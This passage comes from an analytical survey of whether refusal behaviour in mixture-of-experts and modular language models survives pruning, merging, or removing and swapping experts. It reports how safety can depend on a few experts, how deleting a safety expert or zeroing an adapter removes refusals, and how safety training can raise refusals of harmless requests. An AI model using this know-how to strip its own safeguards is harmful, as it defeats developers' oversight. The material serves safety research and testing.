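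Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried to include pruning in their test. They switched off a quarter of the experts using REAP, the rule based on each expert's average contribution, calibrated on ordinary instruction data. Qwen1.5-MoE lost 30 points on school mathematics and OLMoE lost 52, far more than REAP's developers had reported for larger models. They left pruning out because little could be learned from the refusals of models this damaged.

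*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning (removing experts) and merging in two models, with 30 and 21 billion parameters, using varying amounts of safety data. The effects of both depended heavily on that data. One merging method was the most unstable, which agrees with Rasymas and Kvedaras's finding that merging usually did more damage than pruning in commercial tasks. Storing weights in fewer bits also changed behaviour, but less.

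They also found that better benchmark scores can be misleading. Some heavier pruning settings looked less erratic on certain fairness tests, yet the pruned models' answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original model's. These findings mostly concern how much behaviour changes, so they give a developer good reason to test a compressed model but do not establish how many more harmful requests it would answer.

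The sensitivity to safety data makes sense. If the calibration set contains no refusals, the pruning rule has no data showing that experts used only for refusing matter, so it may remove them. The same was true of the experts for Lithuanian when the calibration text was in English.

A developer might hope to settle the question by checking that the pruned model still agrees with the original on safety-related text. Song and Zheng made that kind of comparison for RAZOR. At each position in a text, they compared the original model's probabilities $p$ for the next token with the pruned model's probabilities $q$, using

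$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree completely. Safety was one of eight kinds of text in this comparison, but none of their nine benchmark tasks tests refusal. They warn that agreement on such text does not establish that a model is safe, and recommend separate safety tests before deployment.

A low average divergence can hide a change from refusing to complying. For example, the original model might open its answer with a refusal with probability 0.55 and with compliance with probability 0.45, and pruning might swap the two. The divergence at that token is only 0.02. If the models agree on the other 99 tokens of the text, the average is 0.0002, which looks like near-perfect agreement. But if the model always picks the most probable token, it now complies where it used to refuse. And if the original model was unsafe, a pruned model that matches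 it perfectly is unsafe too.

### Modular models remain untested

All of these experiments used ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Nobody has run a similar test on an expert subset of EMO or on a GRAM model with some modules switched off, and neither EMO nor the GRAM models have had any safety training.

The experiment that replaced the lowest-ranked chosen expert with the next-ranked one comes closest to running an expert subset, where a token also gets a substitute when its preferred expert is absent. Replacing just one expert per layer raised harmful compliance by 5 to 12 points, and a small subset would replace many more. Substitution may do less harm in EMO, whose experts learn to work in restricted pools.

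Lost weight should matter less for a subset of experts if the router computes its probabilities over only those experts, because the probabilities still sum to one. In the four-expert example from the start, the original layer gave its two chosen experts a total weight of 0.881. With expert 3 missing, experts 1 and 4 would get 0.665 and 0.245, a total of 0.910. The routed experts would contribute with about the same strength as before, though the pair would be different.

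SafeStart would help only if the server still held the full model and used a mask to choose the subset. The server could then lift the mask for the prompt and the first eight tokens. An operator who loads only the subset to save memory has no other experts to run, so the model has to refuse harmful requests with every subset the operator plans to use.

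## Keeping safety behaviour when modules are added, removed or replaced

Whether a model still refuses harmful requests after someone changes its modules depends largely on which weights were updated when it was trained to refuse. BAR provides the clearest figures, because Morrison and colleagues repeated their safety tests after adding each separately trained expert.

Their safety score averages five tests. Four measure how often the model handles harmful requests safely, and one measures how often it answers harmless requests that look harmful. The table reports these two kinds of test separately because a model can do better on one by getting worse at the other.

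| Model | Safety score | Harmful requests (average of 4 tests) | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 51.3 | 39.1 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics expert added | 69.5 | 62.2 | 98.8 |
| Code expert added | 72.4 | 65.9 | 98.8 |
| Tool-use expert added | 74.9 | 68.9 | 98.8 |
| Safety expert added | 94.0 | 95.5 | 88.0 |

The safety expert raises the overall score by 19 points and the score on harmful requests by nearly 27. But with it, the model fails about one in eight of the harmless requests.

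The score had already risen by more than 23 points before that, although the other three experts were meant for mathematics, code and tool use. This is probably because Morrison and colleagues mixed general instruction data into each expert's finetuning. They also finetuned experts without that data, and these are the safety scores of each expert paired with the original model's feed-forward networks.

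| Expert | Finetuned on its own subject only | With general data mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 |

Finetuning on mathematics alone made the model less safe than the chat model it came from, even though the chat model's feed-forward networks stayed frozen beside the new expert. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that finetuning ordinary models on school mathematics problems had the same effect, substantially weakening refusals in a Gemma and a Llama model. A module can therefore reduce safety even if its training data contains no harmful text, so a developer who accepts modules from other teams needs to know what each team left out of its training data as well as what it included.

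The tool-use expert shows why the test on harmless requests matters. When finetuned on tool use alone, it scored 89.1 on HarmBench, one of the four tests of harmful requests, compared with 66.6 when its training included general data. But it scored only 62.8 on the harmless requests, and its general abilities fell below those of the original chat model, so some of its apparent safety probably came from being less useful.

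### Never adding a safety expert and deleting one

The score of 74.9 comes from a model that never had a safety expert, so it shows what a developer loses by not training one. An operator who deletes the safety expert from the finished model could get a different result.

Deleting the safety expert from the finished model could leave the score above or below 74.9. Finetuning that expert also changed the embeddings and the output layer, and the averaging step keeps a quarter of that change, which might preserve some tendency to refuse. But the router was trained with the safety expert present. If it relies on that expert for harmful requests, deleting the expert sends those requests to experts that the router had given less weight. Those experts might handle them worse than the ones chosen by a router trained without the safety expert. Morrison and colleagues did not test this, but anyone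 with the finished model could do so by masking the safety expert and repeating the five tests.

They did test running fewer experts per token with the safety expert still available.

| Active experts | Safety |
|---|---|
| 5 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.5 |
| 3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 91.9 |
| 1 | 86.5 |

Safety held up far better than mathematics, which collapsed with fewer than four active experts. Perhaps recognising a harmful request is easier for a router than choosing the right expert at every step of a calculation. These results do not cover the case where an operator saves memory by not loading the safety expert.

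### Safety in its own expert

A separate safety expert is easy to maintain because the developer retrains only that expert and the router when the rules on what to refuse change. In BAR, replacing other experts did little harm to safety. The safety score rose by 1.1 points when Morrison and colleagues replaced the mathematics expert and fell by 0.3 when they replaced the code expert.

The BAR paper suggests that keeping modules separate also protects safety during training. In an ordinary pipeline, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes after the safety training and can erode it. BAR's safety score of 94.0 is higher than the 92.8 and 90.4 of the two retrained models, but the differences are small, and a model that continued its post-training scored 93.1.

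The weakness of this design is that an operator can leave out the safety expert like any other. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes a related design, in which a separate set of weights adjusts the model's predictions and the operator can choose any strength between the base model's behaviour and that of the safety-trained version. This is convenient for a company whose users need different levels of safety, such as children and toxicologists, but if the weights are downloadable, any user can set the strength to zero.

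### Safety in weights that are always on

Shared experts process every token, so safety behaviour trained into them stays active whichever routed experts the operator removes. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four models by adding adapters to the shared experts and freezing everything else. The adapters make up 0.06% to 0.25% of each model's parameters.

The training data consists of about 41,000 prompts, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe answer $y_u$. With $\pi$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer and $\pi_0$ for the original model's probability, training reduces

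$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss falls when the safe answer gains probability relative to the unsafe one, and $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how strongly each pair counts.

The table gives harmful compliance in percent, before and after this training. For the last column, Meng and colleagues also switched off the neurons in the routed experts that seemed most involved in safety, which is the closest their work comes to running a model with some of its experts missing.

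| Model | Shared-expert neurons per layer | All neurons on | Routed safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5,632 | 27.5 → 15.6 | 39.4 → 14.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 2,816 | 61.3 → 8.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1,536 | 20.7 → 2.4 | 48.0 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 512 | 5.8 → 1.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 |

In three of the models, the shared experts made up for much of what the routed experts had lost. The trained Qwen3.5 did worse than the untrained one once the routed neurons were off. Meng and colleagues think that most of this model's safety lies in its routed experts and that training the shared expert may have disturbed it. They suggest using the size of the shared expert to predict how well the method will work. That fits the failure on Qwen3.5, but four models are too few to establish a rule, and DeepSeekMoE gained more than Qwen1.5-MoE despite having half as many shared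 neurons.

Training some routed experts as well as the shared expert can help. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a slightly extended version of the method lowered harmful compliance from 27.5% to 13.1% when only the shared expert was trained, to 22.2% when only three routed experts were trained, and to 8.2% when both were. On prompts written to get around refusals, training only the shared expert worked best, lowering compliance from 66.4% to 56.5%, compared with 61.8% when both were trained.

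Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point in all four models. None of those tests measures refusals of harmless requests, the main drawback of BAR's safety expert.

### Safety in the experts that handle harmful requests

A developer could instead make every expert safe on its own, so that it matters less which ones an operator keeps. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety finetuning doesn't reliably do this. Training can lower the error by teaching the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse. This leaves the unsafe experts unchanged, and the model looks safe as long as the router avoids them.

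Researchers finetuned OLMoE on refusals in the ordinary way, then forced it to process each prompt with the experts that the original model would have chosen. The model handled at least 99% of disguised harmful requests safely with its new routing, but only 54% to 61% with the original routing, depending on the kind of disguise. Much of the apparent safety had therefore come from the choice of experts.

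Their own method, RASA, repairs the unsafe experts in a repeated cycle:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that ask for the same harmful thing, one that the model refuses and one, worded differently, that it answers.
2. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, compute how much more often the router uses it for the answered prompts than for the refused ones, $\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{used} \mid \text{answered}) - P(\text{used} \mid \text{refused})$.
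3. Freeze the router and train only the experts with the largest differences to refuse the prompts that the model had answered.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat both wordings alike.

Freezing the router in step 3 prevents the shortcut, because training can then improve the answers only by changing the experts. The repaired model handled 100% of the disguised requests safely with its own routing and 94% to 96% with the original routing.

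Safety can depend on a small share of a model's experts. The repair covers only 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, and almost all of its effect comes from them. When Liang and colleagues restored the old weights in those experts, the share of requests handled safely fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring them in the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%.

This result means that a team restoring an older copy of a few experts to recover a lost skill could undo most of a safety update, and a mathematics test would not reveal it. Running only a subset of experts carries a similar risk. If a model is safe only because its router avoids certain experts, the subset may force it to use them. Neither RASA nor SEAL has been tested with a task-specific subset, so it is still a guess that the repaired models would handle this better.

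RASA also makes models refuse more harmless requests. After training on several kinds of disguise, Qwen3 refused 24% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 5%. Ordinary safety finetuning led to refusal rates of 50% to 97%. In long conversations with an automated opponent that adapts its requests, even an extended version of RASA kept responses safe in only about half of them.

| Where safety training sits | What happens when other modules go | What a change of safety rules requires |
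|---|---|---|
| Its own expert | It stays if the operator loads that expert | Retraining one expert and the router |
| Shared weights | It stays, but may depend on the missing modules | Retraining the shared weights |
| Every module | Each remaining module has its own | Retraining every module |

A developer who expects users to remove modules has good reason to combine these designs. Basic refusals belong in the always-on weights, since nobody can leave those out by accident. Mixing general instruction data, including refusals, into every module's training takes little extra work and prevents the kind of damage seen in BAR's mathematics-only expert. A separate safety expert can add further protection, provided it is not the only safeguard.

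### Whether modules that are safe alone stay safe together

In BAR, the finished mathematics, code and tool-use experts scored 75.4, 75.3 and 79.1 on safety when each was paired with the original model's feed-forward networks. Together, they scored 74.9, slightly below the lowest of the three. The difference is too small to mean much by itself. Router training may have contributed, since the mathematics pair's score fell from 75.4 to 69.5 after the final round of router training, apparently with no other change.

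Most other evidence comes from model merging, in which a developer adds the weight changes from finetuned models to a base model, each multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$. BAR merges its shared weights in the same way. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three chat models, two added skills, four merging methods and five values of $\lambda$. Adding the mathematics skill did not raise harmful compliance on a fixed set of 400 requests for Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, which started at 20% and 17%, but it did for Mistral, which started at 48%. Whether a harmless module is safe to add can therefore depend on the model it is added to.

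Testing with fixed requests also missed large differences in safety between models. Ma and colleagues extended the test to six chat models and tried several rewordings of each request. Merged versions of two Qwen models and a Gemma model answered 60% to 76% of the harmful requests, while merged versions of Llama and Phi-4 answered 14% to 24%. All of these had looked similarly safe on the fixed requests. Gemma answered 64% before the merge, so merging did not always cause the weakness. A developer therefore needs to run the harder test on both the original and the combined model. Each merge added only one skill, so the study does not show what happens when someone adds several harmless ones.

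The merging method may also affect safety. Ma and colleagues compared four methods and found that their safety results differed by no more than 3.5 points. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges only selected layers, found that one of these methods, TIES, improved safety in one experiment but sometimes increased harmfulness in others. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that combining harmless components can create unexpected vulnerabilities.

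Tests of single modules also can't be enough as a matter of logic. Suppose a harmful task requires two skills, and each of two modules supplies one. Each module passes its test because it can't do the task alone, but a model with both can do it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that combine their capabilities. The proof concerns agents rather than weights and uses a deliberately minimal example, but the same reasoning applies to a model that runs a virology module and a cybersecurity module together.

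Modules trained to prevent harm seem to combine more easily. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trained 14 add-ons for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, each to steer the model away from one category of harm. The model gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time without any add-on, an average of 4.7% with one, and 0.9% with all 14. The add-ons adjust the model's internal vectors and are not experts, so the result is encouraging for a design with several safety experts but does not show that it would work.

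### How many configurations there are to test

GRAM's four modules allow 16 configurations. The main results of Roland and colleagues cover six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Testing all 16 for refusals would be easy, since using the requests and framings of the main SafeStart test would require 1,416 answers per configuration, or about 22,700 in total.

Testing many configurations does produce false alarms. If each one has a 5% chance of failing by luck and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 16 is

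$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56.$$

A developer can require stronger evidence from each test, or rerun any configuration that fails on new requests before deciding that it is unsafe.

Free choice of experts is a different matter. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each. If an operator may keep any 32 in each layer, the number of possible subsets is

$$\binom{64}{32}^{16} \approx \left(1.8 \times 10^{18}\right)^{16} \approx 10^{292}.$$

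Testing a random sample of expert subsets gives only limited assurance about the subsets operators will use. If 300 randomly chosen subsets all pass, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all subsets are unsafe. But operators choose experts that suit a task, such as mathematics or customer service, and the resulting subsets could easily be among the unsafe ones, especially if refusals depend on experts that such tasks seldom use.

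### Keeping the number of tests manageable

The simplest approach is to allow only a fixed list of module subsets. The developer chooses, say, ten subsets for ten kinds of work, tests each one, and has the server reject any other. An operator with an unusual task has to either use a larger subset than necessary, which gives up some of the memory saving, or wait for the developer to add a new one.

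An always-on core makes it more likely that the available configurations pass safety tests. In GRAM, the core would be the natural place for refusal behaviour because it runs in every configuration. In an ordinary MoE model, the developer can identify the experts used in refusals and include them in every subset, much as calibrating on Lithuanian text preserved the experts for Lithuanian.

Safety tests have to use the configuration that users will get. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusal for each model and each reduction method, with the number of experts that each token actually receives. They also want developers of such methods to report separately how refusal changes when the model uses fewer experts to read the prompt and when it uses fewer to write the answer. An operator who loads a subset of experts and also runs fewer per token needs to test the combination,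 even if each change passed separately.

How much to retest after an upgrade depends on the model's design. With four optional modules, each module is on in eight of the 16 configurations. If upgrading a module changes only its own weights, as with separate adapters or FlexOlmo's untuned router, the eight configurations without it are unchanged and need no new test. In BAR, replacing one expert also changes the averaged shared weights and the router, so all 16 need testing again. Morrison and colleagues measured small changes in safety after their upgrades, but those results apply only to the model with every expert present.

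### Who tests a model that users cut down themselves

A company that serves a model from its own computers chooses the configuration and can test it. Once the weights are public, anyone can prune, merge or mask them. Ma and colleagues write that public websites already host tens of thousands of merged models. They assume a well-meaning user who wants a new skill rather than weaker refusals.

The original developer can't test every version that such users might make, but can test the likely ones before release, such as those with a quarter or half of the experts removed by a popular pruning rule. The developer can also publish the safety requests, the judge and the full model's results so that others can compare their own versions with the full model. The person who uploads a pruned model is in the best position to run that comparison and post the result, because they are the first to know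 exactly which experts are missing. A business that offers the model to customers should still test the version it serves, because its own settings may change the model again.

One could object that cutting down a public model adds no risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes this argument about mixing a chat model's weights with those of its base model. The argument is that the base model is already public, so a mixture gives nobody a more dangerous tool than they already had. Mixing in more of the base model lowered scores on a test of toxic text, while scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

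That is a reasonable argument about people who want a model without refusals. It doesn't apply to a school that installs a smaller version and assumes that it refuses what the original refused, or to cases where the developer has published only the safety-trained model.

For well-meaning users, better defaults would probably achieve more than instructions. A pruning program could include refusals in its standard calibration text and run a short safety test when it finishes. Meng and colleagues have published safety adapters of 75 to 135 MB for their four models, which users can merge into the weights without slowing the model. None of these measures would stop someone from deliberately removing the refusals. After finetuning on harmful examples, the models with SEAL's adapters still answered between 47% and 87% of harmful requests.
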